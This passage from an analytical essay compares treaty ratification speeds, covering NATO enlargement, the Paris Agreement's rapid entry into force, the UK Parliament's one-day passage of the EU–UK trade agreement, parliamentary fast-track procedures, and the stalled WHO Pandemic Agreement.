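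The total time hardly improved. When Stoltenberg pledged in July 2022 that the accession would be "the fastest in history", he noted that the previous one had taken about a year. The allies ratified Finland's protocol faster than North Macedonia's but slightly slower than Croatia's. They had also been faster when the alliance had fewer members, bringing West Germany's protocol into force in 194 days in 1955 and Spain's in 170 days in 1982, according to the dates Garcia gives.

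Turkey took 273 days to ratify Finland's accession protocol, and Hungary took 269. Both times were within the countries' ranges for the four earlier protocols, which were 131 to 338 days for Turkey and 53 to 272 for Hungary. Their delay stood out because nearly every other member had ratified months earlier. Sweden's protocol took them much longer than any of the previous ones, at 570 days for Turkey and 611 for Hungary.

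The U.S. Senate acted almost as quickly on NATO accession protocols in 2003, without a crisis, as it did in 2022, and most of the time saved in 2022 came from the president's part of the process. In 2003, the Senate consented to seven protocols 43 days after they were signed and 28 days after President Bush submitted them, according to the dates in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Accession of the Republic of Latvia*. In 2022, it consented 23 days after submission. *An opportunity cost theory of US treaty behavior* presents the 2003 vote as a rare example of Senate speed, but the United States did not ratify the protocols until February 2004, when Bush signed the ratification document 293 days after the vote. In 2022, President Biden signed six days after the vote.

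Bush probably saw no reason to hurry, since the United States and Turkey were the last allies to deposit their ratifications, both on the same day. Canada's record also suggests that much of the usual wait is idle time. Canada ratified Estonia's protocol in 2 days but took 291 days to ratify Montenegro's, although both were short, standard texts.

The 2021 reform of the euro rescue fund gives a rough idea of how long European governments take to ratify a less routine treaty. Its median signatory took 307 days, while the median ally took 162 to 251 days in the four earlier NATO enlargements and 40 days for Finland's protocol. On these figures, the routine nature of the protocols saved the median ally about 55 to 145 days and the crisis saved another 120 to 210, which would be roughly half to four-fifths of the total time saved.

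This probably overstates the effect of the crisis, because Finland and Sweden were also stronger candidates than Montenegro or North Macedonia. The effects of the crisis and the candidates' strength also depend on each other, because even a frightened government can ratify within days only if the text is ready and its parliament already understands what it is approving.

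## The Paris Agreement enters into force, 2016

The Paris Agreement requires each party to set its own target for greenhouse gas emissions, submit a new one every five years and report on its progress. Governments adopted it on 12 December 2015 and could sign it from 22 April 2016. It entered into force on 4 November 2016, 196 days after signing opened, whereas the Kyoto Protocol had taken nearly seven years. A political deadline explains the speed better than any sudden crisis. The United States was to elect a new president on 8 November, and the Republican candidate, Donald Trump, had said in May that he would cancel the agreement. Many governments wanted it in force before the vote.

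### What the deadline protected

Until a treaty enters into force, a state that has ratified it can normally take back its consent. Under Article 28 of the Paris Agreement, quoted in the United Nations' *Paris Agreement* (2025), once the agreement is in force a party must wait three years before giving notice of withdrawal, and the notice takes effect a year later. If the agreement entered into force before the 2016 US election, the next president could not complete an exit until almost the end of a four-year term.

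The annual UN climate conference gave governments another reason to hurry. It opened in Marrakech on 7 November, a day before the US election, so we can't tell from the dates alone which deadline mattered more. The agreement would enter into force thirty days after its conditions were met, so governments had to meet them by 8 October to have it in force when the conference opened. They met them on 5 October, and the agreement entered into force on 4 November. RIFS (2016), a research institute in Potsdam, called this unusually rapid for a climate treaty.

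### The double threshold

To enter into force, the agreement needed at least 55 parties that together accounted for at least 55 per cent of global emissions, according to *Paris Agreement*, a status page kept by the UN climate secretariat (UNFCCC). By the official count, China produced about 20 per cent of emissions, the United States about 18 per cent and the 28 members of the European Union (EU) together about 12 per cent. The Kyoto Protocol had counted only industrialised countries' emissions towards its own 55 per cent condition, so China's ratification could not help to meet it.

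The table shows how much the rest of the world had to contribute, depending on which of the two largest emitters joined. The rest of the world produced about 62 per cent of emissions.

| Who joins | Share secured | Still needed from other countries | Needed as a part of those countries' emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0% | 55% | 89% |
| United States only | 18% | 37% | 60% |
| China only | 20% | 35% | 56% |
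| Both | 38% | 17% | 27% |

If neither the United States nor China had joined, Russia could have blocked the agreement alone, because it produced about 7.5 per cent of global emissions and the remaining countries' combined share, including Russia's, exceeded the emissions threshold by only 7 percentage points. Russia did not join until 2019. Once both the United States and China had joined, no other country could block the agreement alone, and governments could reach the threshold without waiting for the slowest large emitters.

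The agreement still needed parties with another 17 per cent of global emissions to join within about a month. A week after the American and Chinese ratifications, 27 parties with 39 per cent of emissions had joined, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Paris Agreement* (2016). The 25 parties other than the United States and China accounted for only about 1 per cent. A White House official expected another 35 countries to join by the end of the year, which would have brought the total to almost 56 per cent. Because the threshold was 55 per cent, this left little room for delay by a country such as Japan or Brazil.

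UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon invited governments to deposit their ratifications at a ceremony on 21 September, and 31 did so. This brought in enough parties to meet the required number and raised the parties' combined share of emissions to about 48 per cent. India added about 4 percentage points on 2 October. Japan did not ratify in time, but by then the EU had found a way to join sooner than expected.

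### Why the United States and China moved together

American governments had long faced the objection that a climate agreement would restrain the United States and leave China free. In 1997 the Senate resolved, 95 to 0, that the country should not join an agreement that required emission cuts only from developed countries, as Bodansky (2015) recounts in *Legal Options for U.S. Acceptance of a New Climate Change Agreement*. The Kyoto Protocol, which negotiators adopted later that year, exempted developing countries from such cuts, and President Clinton never submitted it to the Senate.

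President Obama and China's president, Xi Jinping, announced their countries' climate targets together in November 2014. In March 2016 they promised to sign the Paris Agreement on the first day it was open for signature and to join it that year. They handed their ratification documents to UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon at the same event in Hangzhou on 3 September, 134 days after signing opened.

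Simultaneous ratification by China and the United States probably did more to persuade other governments than to reassure the two countries about each other. Other governments could now expect the agreement to take effect and to cover the two largest emitters. Ratifying together also meant that neither country had to go first and hope the other would follow, but that risk was fairly small because each country chose its own target and had no legal duty to meet it.

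According to RIFS, 97 parties with around 70 per cent of emissions had ratified by 4 November. Without the United States, the total would have been about 52 per cent, just short of the threshold. Japan's ratification on 8 November would probably have closed the gap. After the thirty-day wait, the agreement would have entered into force around 8 December, before Trump took office on 20 January 2017. But the United States would not have been a party. Unless Obama had joined the agreement in his last weeks in office, Trump could have kept the country out without having to give notice or wait.

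### How the EU joined before all its members

Both the EU and its member states had to join the Paris Agreement, because it covers matters on which each makes law. The EU had waited to ratify the Kyoto Protocol until every member was ready, and they had all ratified on the same day. The Congressional Research Service reported that in September 2016 most commentators did not expect the EU to join the Paris Agreement until 2017.

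On 30 September, EU environment ministers agreed that the EU could join alongside whichever members had finished their own procedures. The European Parliament consented on 4 October. The next day the EU deposited its ratification together with Germany, France, Austria, Hungary, Malta, Portugal and Slovakia.

The agreement does not allow double counting, so the EU's own ratification did not add the emissions of members that had yet to ratify. Only the share of the seven members that had ratified counted, about 4.5 per cent of the global total instead of 12, but this was enough to meet the threshold for entry into force. Canada and a few smaller countries also joined that day, which raised the total to 74 parties with more than 58 per cent of emissions, according to UNESCO (2016).

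The last EU member ratified in October 2017, so the EU would have joined a year later than it did if it had kept to its earlier practice of waiting for every member. As with the euro rescue treaty's 90 per cent rule, governments gained time by not waiting for the slowest member. Here they changed only the EU's own practice and did not have to renegotiate the agreement's text.

### The American executive agreement

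A US president can make an executive agreement without the Senate vote that a treaty needs, and it is just as binding on the United States under international law. Executive agreements make up about 95 per cent of the international agreements the country has joined, according to Bodansky. NRDC's *Advice and Resent* reports that Secretary of State John Kerry said shortly before the Paris conference that the outcome was "definitively not going to be a treaty".

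Bodansky, writing seven months before governments adopted the agreement, identified three sources of authority the president could rely on. The Constitution lets him communicate with foreign governments, which covers exchanging targets and progress reports. Existing statutes, above all the Clean Air Act, let his administration regulate carbon dioxide. In 1992 the Senate had approved the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), which already required its parties to adopt climate programmes and report on them. A new agreement that only elaborated on those duties arguably fell within the Senate's original consent.

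This reasoning depended on what the new agreement required. The United States had pledged to cut emissions to 26–28 per cent below their 2005 level by 2025, but no American law set such a limit. A legal duty to meet the pledge, or even to carry it out through domestic law, would have weighed in favour of asking the Senate or Congress for approval, as would new binding promises of money.

The negotiators therefore made the procedures binding but not the targets. A late draft said that developed countries "shall" adopt economy-wide emission targets, but the conference changed the word to "should" before adopting the text because the American delegation could not accept a binding duty. As in the 1963 test ban, governments left out the obligation that would have been hardest to get through the US Senate. *Legal Traditions and the Ratification of the Paris Agreement* (Fredriksson, Sharma and Wollscheid,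 2024) describes the pledges as non-binding and finds that this suited countries with common-law systems, which ratified sooner.

The main objection was based on an exchange from 1992, when the Senate was considering the UNFCCC. The Foreign Relations Committee asked whether the Senate would also vote on any later protocol with targets and timetables for emissions, and the administration of George H. W. Bush replied that it would expect to submit one. Critics could reasonably argue that Paris was such an agreement, since targets were its central element. Obama's defenders could answer that the exchange concerned legally binding targets and did not bind a later president.

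State Department guidance doesn't settle whether the agreement needed a Senate vote. Two of the factors officials must consider, whether an agreement involves commitments or risks for the whole nation and what Congress prefers, favoured a vote. Another, the need to conclude an agreement promptly, favoured acting without one. Members of Congress introduced four resolutions in 2015 to declare that the agreement should go to the Senate, but none advanced. Bodansky expected a court challenge to be difficult, because judges often treat such disputes as political and few people could show that the agreement itself had harmed them.

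The executive route served more to avoid a probable defeat in the Senate than to save time. The Senate could act quickly on a climate agreement it supported, and had approved the UNFCCC less than five months after its adoption. In 2016, however, Republicans held 54 of the 100 seats, and at least 21 of them would have had to vote for the Paris Agreement for it to pass. Fourteen Republican senators warned that the "rush to ratification" had left the agreement vulnerable to "legal challenges and political shifts", according to ExchangeMonitor's *GHG Daily Monitor Vol. 1 No. 204*.

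### Approval by China's Standing Committee

In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify treaties and other important agreements. The full congress has almost 3,000 deputies and normally meets once a year, in March. The committee has about 175 members, handles most legislation between those meetings, and usually meets every two months for about a week.

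After China signs a treaty, the foreign ministry and any other ministry concerned submit it to the State Council, the country's cabinet, which reviews it and sends it to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress. The committee's chairman, vice-chairmen and secretary-general propose the agenda. If a majority of all members approve the treaty, the president then ratifies it. The committee approved the Paris Agreement on 3 September, the last day of a session that began on 29 August, and President Xi Jinping presented the ratification document in Hangzhou the same day.

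The Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress rarely rejects a proposal that the Communist Party's leaders support, so the timing of its sessions delays ratification more than the vote does. The committee can also meet at short notice, as it did in July 2023, when it announced a special session one day in advance and replaced the foreign minister. A regular session ended in early July 2016, so China could probably have ratified the Paris Agreement sooner. China's leaders seem to have waited so that they could act with the United States.

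### Two American withdrawals

President Trump announced on 1 June 2017 that he intended to withdraw the United States from the agreement (Leggett and Lattanzio 2017, *Climate Change*). He had good grounds for acting without Congress, because lawyers generally accept that a president who can make an executive agreement on his own authority can also end it (Mulligan 2018, *Withdrawal from International Agreements*).

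| President | Formal step | Date | Took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama | Joined | 3 September 2016 | 4 November 2016 |
| Trump | Gave notice of withdrawal | 4 November 2019 | 4 November 2020 |
| Biden | Rejoined | 20 January 2021 | 19 February 2021 |
| Trump | Gave notice of withdrawal | 27 January 2025 | 27 January 2026 |

The exit clause kept the United States in the agreement until the last eleven weeks of Trump's first term, so governments achieved what they had wanted from the 2016 deadline. But the membership was only formal, because the agreement could not compel his administration to meet Obama's emissions target. The three-year bar on giving notice had expired by 2025, so Trump's second withdrawal took only the one-year notice period.

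Senate approval might not have prevented either exit. Bodansky had argued that the choice of route did not affect a later president's legal ability to withdraw, although a Senate vote might show broader support and so make withdrawal less likely. The Senate approved the UNFCCC without opposition in 1992, but Trump still gave notice of withdrawal on 27 February 2026, to take effect a year later (United Nations, 2026).

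The legal scholar Harold Koh has proposed a rule under which leaving an agreement would require as much legislative approval as joining it. His rule would protect the UNFCCC, but Nevitt and Patel (2026) point out in *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?* that no court has adopted it. In 1979, the Supreme Court declined to decide whether President Carter could end a defence treaty with Taiwan without legislative approval. The Obama administration therefore gave up little legal protection by avoiding the Senate, and seeking a Senate vote would probably have kept the United States out of the Paris Agreement.

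Executive agreements are also easy to rejoin, as Biden showed within a day of taking office. A future president would first have to return to the UNFCCC, because only its parties can belong to the Paris Agreement. Nevitt and Patel think the Senate's 1992 consent still stands, which would allow a president to rejoin both within 120 days. But Joanna Depledge, who studies climate negotiations at Cambridge, argues in Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* (2026) that the United States would need a new Senate vote and so cannot return for now.

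EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026) reported that eighteen members of the US House of Representatives travelled to the UN climate conference in Türkiye in November 2026 to press for renewed cooperation. The United States was still outside the agreement, which had 194 parties when the second US withdrawal took effect.

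## The EU–UK trade agreement of 2020 and expedited parliamentary procedures

The United Kingdom left the EU on 31 January 2020, but EU law continued to apply there during a transition period that ended at 11 p.m. on 31 December. On 24 December, after almost ten months of talks, the two sides agreed on a 1,246-page Trade and Cooperation Agreement to govern their relations afterwards. They signed it on 30 December, and on the same day the British Parliament passed the act needed to carry it out. Four weeks later, Russia's parliament also took a single day to approve the extension of New START, but that bill only changed the treaty's expiry date.

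The agreement applied provisionally from 1 January 2021 and entered into force on 1 May, according to the European Commission's *EU-UK Trade and Cooperation Agreement* (2021). That was 122 days after signature, well within the twelve-month test.

### The 21-day rule and how Parliament set it aside

In the United Kingdom, the government can ratify treaties without a vote of approval from Parliament, which has only a limited power to object. Under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, a minister must publish the treaty and formally present it to Parliament. According to the explanatory notes to the *European Union (Withdrawal Agreement) Act 2020* (2020), the government may then ratify once 21 sitting days have passed without either chamber resolving against it. If the House of Lords objects, the government can still ratify after a minister explains why it should. If the House of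 Commons objects, the government must wait another 21 sitting days, and the Commons can object again.

Fowler (2020) calculated in *Parliament’s role in scrutinising the UK-EU Trade and Cooperation Agreement* that the government would have had to present the agreement by mid-November to finish by the end of 2020. The 2010 act allows an exception if a minister thinks that a treaty should "exceptionally" be ratified without the wait. The minister must give Parliament the reasons and cannot use the exception after either chamber has voted against the treaty.

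The government did not use the exception. Instead, Section 36 of the *European Union (Future Relationship) Act 2020* waived the normal rule for the trade agreement. Parliament had done the same for the withdrawal agreement in January. MPs therefore voted on the waiver, but they had to accept or reject it with the rest of the bill.

Parliament had a vote only because the agreement required changes to British law. Otherwise, Fowler points out, the government could legally have signed, applied and ratified it by 1 January without involving Parliament. In the United Kingdom, even a provisionally applied treaty does not change domestic law until Parliament legislates. A House of Lords committee had asked why Britain was not using provisional application to gain time for scrutiny, as the EU was. The minister responsible, Lord True (2020), in *Report on the EU (Future Relationship) Bill*, replied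 that Britain was also applying the agreement provisionally, but still needed the act first.

### One day in Parliament

In each chamber, a bill normally goes through a debate on its principles, detailed examination in committee, a report stage for further amendments, and a final reading. Fox (2020), in *Expediting of the European Union (Future Relationship) Bill through Parliament*, lists the recommended gaps between these stages, which add up to about ten weeks for a long bill.

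The government published the bill shortly before 2 p.m. on 29 December, and the Commons began work at 9.30 the next morning. MPs had less than 20 hours to read 80 pages of legislation and 76 pages of notes, then about five hours to debate them. The Speaker confirmed that there would be no time to debate amendments (Randolph, *Henry VIII Powers in The European Union (Future Relationship) Act 2020*, 2020). The Commons backed the bill by 521 votes to 73, Euronews reported. In the Lords, the government moved to suspend the rule against taking two stages on one day and to skip the committee stage (Parallel Parliament, *Wednesday 30th December 2020*, 2020). The bill received royal assent on 31 December.

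Governments often speed up bills in one chamber. Fox counts 117 bills that passed all their Commons stages in a single day between 1979 and 2020, excluding some routine financial bills. It is much rarer for both chambers to finish a bill on the same day. The only earlier case since 2006 was a two-clause Northern Ireland bill in March 2007.

Either chamber could have rejected the government's timetable. The Commons could have voted it down, and the government had no majority in the Lords, so it needed agreement from other parties there. But the transition period was due to end the next day, 31 December 2020, so the only practical alternative was to have no agreement in place.

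### What the critics said

Fowler, a researcher at the Hansard Society, which studies the British Parliament, called Parliament's role a "farce" and an abdication of its duty to scrutinise the government. She compared it with Parliament's handling of the bill for the Single European Act, the treaty that created the EU's single market. The Commons considered that bill on five days over three months, and finished a year before the treaty was due to take effect.

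Two House of Lords committees complained that they could not do their normal work. The Constitution Committee had the bill for less than a day. Its chair, Baroness Taylor, told the Lords that the bill failed "all the tests for achieving good-quality legislation", according to Parallel Parliament's *European Union (Future Relationship) Bill Debate* (2020). The Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee, which checks whether bills give ministers too much power to make law, published its report, *European Union (Future Relationship) Act 2020* (2021), on 6 January, a week after the bill had passed.

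Section 31 allows ministers to implement the agreement by regulations that can change almost any act of Parliament, including the 2020 act itself. Among other limits, these regulations cannot impose new taxes or create crimes punishable by more than two years in prison. In its report, the committee thought that regulations creating or widening a criminal offence should always have needed a vote in Parliament, as should all regulations under Section 21, which can authorise customs officials to search people and vehicles.

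The committee called Section 29 "highly unusual". Under this section, all existing domestic law takes effect with whatever changes the agreement requires, even though nobody has written those changes down. If an old regulation on lorry drivers conflicts with the agreement, for example, courts must read it as if it complied. Its text stays the same, so a haulage firm has to compare the two documents to work out its obligations. According to Parallel Parliament, Lord Pannick, a barrister, accepted in the same debate that this was necessary as an emergency measure. But he wanted Section 29 to expire after six months, by which time ministers would have had to amend the affected laws one by one.

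### The government's defence

The government answered its critics in *Territorial extent and application*, part of the act's explanatory notes, where it said it had been unable to give Parliament more time. It argued that existing law was not sufficient, that the bill needed royal assent before the transition ended, and that it could not finish drafting the bill until the negotiations were over.

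This explains why Parliament had only a week after the talks finished, but not why they finished so late. The Constitution Committee accepted that fast-tracking had become necessary, but blamed the government's own actions. Lilly similarly argues in *The Brexit deal is the latest case of the government's disregard* that the government let the negotiations drag on. The government could have sought to extend the transition before the deadline for doing so passed at the end of June. But an extension might only have delayed the rush, since negotiators on both sides had reasons to keep their final concessions until the deadline.

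MPs also bear some responsibility. In January 2020 they voted 347 to 251 against an amendment that would have required the Commons to approve the future agreement and given committees time to report on it. The minister opposing the amendment said it would make concluding negotiations by the end of the year "very challenging indeed".

The government also rejected two safeguards that the Constitution Committee had recommended in 2009 for fast-tracked bills. According to Washminster's *Fast Track Legislation* (2009), these were a presumption that the act would expire unless Parliament renewed it, and a review of how it was working, ideally within a year. The government said neither suited an act implementing a treaty. This is a reasonable argument against an expiry date for the whole act, because the United Kingdom would have broken the agreement if the act had lapsed, but a weak one against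 a review, which would not have affected any treaty obligation. The committee replied that Parliament could not amend the treaty but could still examine how the act put it into effect, according to UK Parliament's *Lords urge post-legislative scrutiny of EU Future Relationship Bill* (2020).

In the UK Parliament's *Update on the European Union (Future Relationship) Act 2020* (2021), a minister reported that the Scottish Parliament withheld its consent to the bill and that the Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures did not vote on a consent motion. By convention, the UK Parliament does not normally legislate on devolved matters without such consent, but this convention is not legally binding.

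More time could well have changed the act, because the committees mainly objected to powers that Parliament could have narrowed without changing the agreement. It probably would not have changed the decision to approve the agreement, because the majority was very large and most opponents of the terms did not want to leave the transition without an agreement.

### How the EU gained four months

The European Parliament declined to rush its consent in the last week of 2020. Instead, the EU's member governments, meeting in the Council, authorised signature and provisional application on 29 December. *Council Decision (EU) 2020/2252* (2020) cites the approaching deadline and the need for proper scrutiny as reasons.

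EU treaties allow the Council to apply an agreement provisionally on a proposal from the European Commission. The Council had classed the trade agreement as an association agreement, which requires unanimity, so any of the 27 governments could have stopped it. The European Parliament could only refuse its consent later, when doing so would have ended arrangements already in use. Fowler thought the British Parliament had been in a better position in this respect, since it at least voted before the agreement applied.

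Negotiators finished too late for anyone to check the legal wording in all 24 official languages before the signing. Provisional application was due to end on 28 February, but the Parliament and the Council needed the corrected versions first. The EU and the UK therefore extended it to 30 April, as EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2021)64* (2021) explains. The corrected texts retroactively replaced the signed ones.

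The European Parliament consented to the agreement by 660 votes to 5, with 32 abstentions (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2021). It did so on 27 April, and the Council gave its final approval on 29 April, one day before provisional application would have ended (Council of the European Union, *Council Decision (EU) 2021/689*, 2021).

The EU saved more time by concluding the agreement alone. Many of its large agreements also need ratification by every member state, under each country's constitution. The EU and Canada, for example, signed such a trade agreement in October 2016 and began applying most of it provisionally in September 2017, but several national parliaments had still not approved it seven years after the signing. In 2020 the Council decided that the EU could conclude the UK agreement without national ratifications, because an agreement with a former member was exceptional.

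### Shortcuts in other parliaments

Several other countries have procedures that speed up a legislature's approval of a treaty. These procedures differ most in how many people it takes to block their use.

| Procedure | What it saves | Who can invoke it | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom: all stages in one day | About ten weeks of recommended gaps | The government proposes it | A majority in either chamber |
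| France: accelerated procedure | Waits before debate, and a second reading in each chamber | The government | The agenda-setting bodies of both chambers, acting together |
| Germany: shortened deadlines | Days between stages in the Bundestag | A parliamentary group or 5 per cent of members | More than a third of members present |
| Netherlands: tacit approval | A debate and vote | The government | Either chamber, or a fifth of the members of either |
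| Japan: thirty-day rule | The upper house's approval | Nobody, as it is automatic | Not the upper house |
| EU: provisional application | The wait for the European Parliament | The Commission proposes it and the Council decides | Any member government, if the Council must be unanimous |

In France, the first chamber must normally wait six weeks after the government submits a bill before debating it, and the second chamber must wait four weeks after receiving it. The accelerated procedure in Articles 42 and 45 of the constitution removes both waits. It also lets the government send a disputed bill to a joint committee of the two chambers after one reading in each instead of two. The government used this procedure for the euro rescue treaty in 2012, and the Senate approved the bill on 28 February, 26 days after the signing.

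The rules of the German Bundestag set minimum intervals of a few days between the stages of a bill, and two-thirds of the members present can vote to shorten them. Such a vote needs support from beyond a narrow government majority, so it is most useful when the main parties already agree. The Bundestag and the Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states, both approved the admission of Finland and Sweden to NATO on 8 July 2022, three days after the allies signed the protocols. Government bills also normally go first to the Bundesrat for up to six weeks, but members of the Bundestag can avoid that wait by introducing the bill themselves.

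The Dutch government can present a treaty to both chambers of parliament and treat it as approved if nobody asks for an express vote within thirty days. This saves parliamentary time on uncontroversial treaties, but it is poorly suited to emergencies because the thirty days must pass even if everyone agrees. Parliament instead approved the NATO accession protocols for Finland and Sweden by an express vote, which it completed on 12 July 2022, a week after the signing.

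Under Article 61 of Japan's constitution, a treaty that the lower house has approved counts as approved by the whole parliament if the upper house does not act within thirty days. The best-known use was in 1960, for a revised security treaty with the United States that many Japanese opposed. Police removed Socialist members who were blocking the Speaker, and shortly after midnight on 20 May the lower house approved the treaty while the opposition was absent. The house had also extended the session, which would otherwise have ended before the thirty days were up. The upper house never voted, and the treaty was approved automatically on 19 June.

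Legislatures can also save time by leaving the decision to a smaller body or to the executive, as China and the United States did with the Paris Agreement.

### What a faster procedure cannot shorten

An expedited procedure needs a majority that already wants the result. In October 2019 the British government asked the Commons to pass a withdrawal bill in three days. MPs supported the bill in principle but rejected the timetable, and the United Kingdom left the EU three months later than planned. In December 2020 the Commons accepted a far tighter timetable for the trade agreement because the government now had a large majority, most of the opposition supported the bill, and there was no time left to ask for an extension.

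When people disagree deeply about a treaty, a shortcut can get it approved without settling the dispute. In Japan, protests grew much larger because of how the vote was held in May 1960. The government had to cancel a visit by President Eisenhower, and Prime Minister Nobusuke Kishi announced his resignation on 23 June, the day Japan and the United States ratified the treaty.

Faster parliamentary stages do not shorten court review. Germany could not ratify the euro rescue treaty until the Constitutional Court ruled, 75 days after both chambers had approved it. Some countries have separate rules to limit this delay. France's Constitutional Council normally has a month to rule on a law, including one that authorises ratification, but the government can reduce this to eight days by declaring the matter urgent.

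Drafting domestic law is harder to speed up, because officials have to find each conflict with the treaty and decide how to resolve it. In December 2020 the British government postponed much of this work by using the catch-all wording of Section 29 and giving ministers power to make detailed changes later. This was possible because Britain had applied EU law until the day before the agreement took effect, so most of its rules already covered the same subjects. When a treaty creates an entirely new duty, officials have less existing law to adapt, and they must first decide which authority should enforce the duty and what powers that authority needs.

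## Crises that were followed by slow ratification

COVID-19 killed far more people than any of the crises behind the fast treaties, but by mid-November 2026 no state had been able to sign the treaty that governments negotiated in response. According to Chatham House, the official death toll is more than 7 million, and estimates of excess deaths range from 19.2 million to 36.3 million. The treaty that governments signed in response to the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 took more than seven years after signing to enter into force, and the one they signed after the *Titanic* sank never did. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments acted within weeks, but through the UN Security Council rather than by ratifying a treaty.

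### The Pandemic Agreement

The World Health Organization (WHO) declared COVID-19 an international emergency on 30 January 2020. More than twenty national leaders called for a pandemic treaty in March 2021. The World Health Assembly, where WHO's member states meet, convened a special session in November 2021, 22 months after the declaration, and set up a negotiating body (China Daily, 2025). After Chernobyl, by contrast, governments opened two conventions for signature within five months.

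The negotiators of the Pandemic Agreement had until May 2024 to finish. In a report published by WHO, they told that month's World Health Assembly that they had not reached consensus, and the Assembly gave them more time. *The Pandemic Agreement is Adopted* (Greenup and Morich, 2025) lists the issues that still divided them in early 2025, including disease prevention, the transfer of technology to poorer countries, supply chains and the sharing of pathogens. The United States had stopped taking part after President Trump announced that it would leave WHO. Some observers thought that its absence and cuts to health funding made the other delegations more willing to compromise.

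The last dispute was over whether governments could compel manufacturers to share their know-how in a crisis. Negotiators resolved it on 16 April 2025 with a footnote defining the phrase "as mutually agreed". At the Assembly in May, Slovakia unexpectedly demanded a vote in committee, and the committee approved the agreement by 124 to 0 with 11 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it by consensus on 20 May, according to WHO's *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly* (2025). That was 1,937 days after the emergency declaration.

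The agreement demands fairly little of its parties. Chatham House points out that the agreement's guidance on equitable access to vaccines and on long-term funding is either missing or non-binding. Article 22 denies WHO any authority to order lockdowns, vaccinations or travel bans. In 1963 and 1986, governments agreed quickly once they had left out the hardest questions. They also set aside the hardest question in 2025, but decided that the agreement could not open for signature until they had settled it.

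### The annex that holds up signature

That question is how to share pathogens and the benefits of studying them. Countries would quickly hand over samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and receive a share of the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. The agreement sets out only the principles and leaves the details to an annex. Under Article 31, reproduced by "The World and Japan" Database (2025), states can sign the agreement only after the Assembly adopts that annex.

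Developed countries want users to have anonymous access to the genetic sequences. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* explains the objection. If nobody knows which company used a sequence, nobody can enforce its obligations, so developing countries would give up their pathogens with no guarantee of receiving vaccines. The signature rule protects these countries from joining before they know what they will get in return, but it also lets a dispute over the annex delay the rest of the agreement.

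The Assembly told a working group to submit the Pandemic Agreement's annex by May 2026 (WHO, 2025). On 1 May 2026 the group asked for more time (WHO, 2026). The Assembly extended the deadline to May 2027, or to an earlier special session, according to the Pan American Health Organization. Colombia has suggested voting on contentious issues, according to Health Policy Watch's *Member States Support Extending Talks on Pandemic Agreement Annex, Propose New ‘Method’*. A vote could produce an annex sooner, but outvoted countries with large vaccine industries might then refuse to ratify the agreement.

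The working group's ninth meeting ended on 13 November 2026 without an annex. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reported progress on access and benefits, with three more sessions planned for January, February and March. In WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), governments again promised to finish in time for the Assembly in May 2027.

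The Pandemic Agreement will then need sixty ratifications and will enter into force thirty days after the sixtieth. Those ratifications can come from any states, so it could enter into force without the countries that make most of the world's vaccines. WHO's tobacco convention, the only earlier treaty adopted under the same article of its constitution, took about twenty months from its opening for signature to enter into force, and it needed only forty ratifications. At that pace, a Pandemic Agreement that opened in mid-2027 would take effect in early 2029, nine years after the emergency declaration.

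Helen Clark, who co-chaired an independent panel on the pandemic, has urged governments to prepare their national procedures now so that they can ratify quickly, according to *Pandemic treaty must secure rights for poorest*. If another pandemic comes before they ratify, the Assembly's resolution only urges states to take suitable measures "on a voluntary basis". This is much weaker than the provisional application that several governments accepted after Chernobyl.

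### Health regulations that bind by silence

Governments had more success in amending the International Health Regulations, an older set of binding rules on reporting and containing outbreaks. The United States and forty other countries first proposed changes more than two years before the World Health Assembly approved them, according to *The United States Endorses Amendments to the International Health Regulations* (2024). The Assembly adopted the amendments by consensus on 1 June 2024. They include a new category, "pandemic emergency", for the gravest threats.

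The Pandemic Agreement binds only states that ratify it, whereas amendments to the regulations bind every member that does not reject them or enter a reservation in time (South Centre, 2025). According to a ministerial statement published by UK Parliament, WHO notified governments of the amendments on 19 September 2024, and governments had until 19 July 2025 to object. The amendments entered into force on 19 September 2025, as WHO (2025) confirmed.

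The amendments entered into force 475 days after adoption, which was slower than most of the fast cases. But they took effect for nearly all countries on the same day, and governments knew the date a year in advance. Each government could still review the changes at home, as Britain did during the ten months. Under the regulations, a government that never decides is bound by the changes, whereas it would stay outside a treaty.

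The objection period also gave governments time to change their minds. The United States helped negotiate the amendments and joined the consensus, as WHO's director-general pointed out in Health Policy Watch's *US rejection of international rules on health threats is based on inaccuracies*. It then elected a new president, whose administration rejected them in July 2025, according to *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules* (Aboulenein, 2025). *USA and Italy refuse to sign amendments to International Health Regulations* (9colonne) reports that two US cabinet members said the amendments endangered the country's right to set its own health policy. Italy also rejected them. Policy Circle counts eleven rejections among 196 parties, but the article misdates the Pandemic Agreement, so the number is uncertain.

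States could consent by silence only because they had already ratified WHO's constitution, which lets the Assembly make regulations on a short list of subjects such as quarantine. Sharing vaccines and paying for preparedness fall largely outside that list. Article 28 of the Pandemic Agreement similarly lets its parties choose to make later technical annexes binding on every party that does not object within six months. This rule cannot speed up the annex on pathogens, because it applies only once the agreement is in force.

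### Terrorist financing after 11 September 2001

In December 1999 the UN General Assembly adopted a convention that requires states to make financing terrorism a crime and to be able to freeze the money involved. It opened for signature in January 2000 and needed 22 ratifications. On 11 September 2001 its four parties were Botswana, Sri Lanka, the United Kingdom and Uzbekistan. The other eighteen ratifications followed within six months, and the convention entered into force on 10 April 2002.

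The International Convention for the Suppression of the Financing of Terrorism entered into force 27 months after it opened for signature, but only seven months after the September 11 attacks. The crisis therefore sped up ratification considerably, though less so in the United States. The Senate consented in December 2001, but the government waited to ratify until June 2002, after Congress had passed the necessary criminal law.

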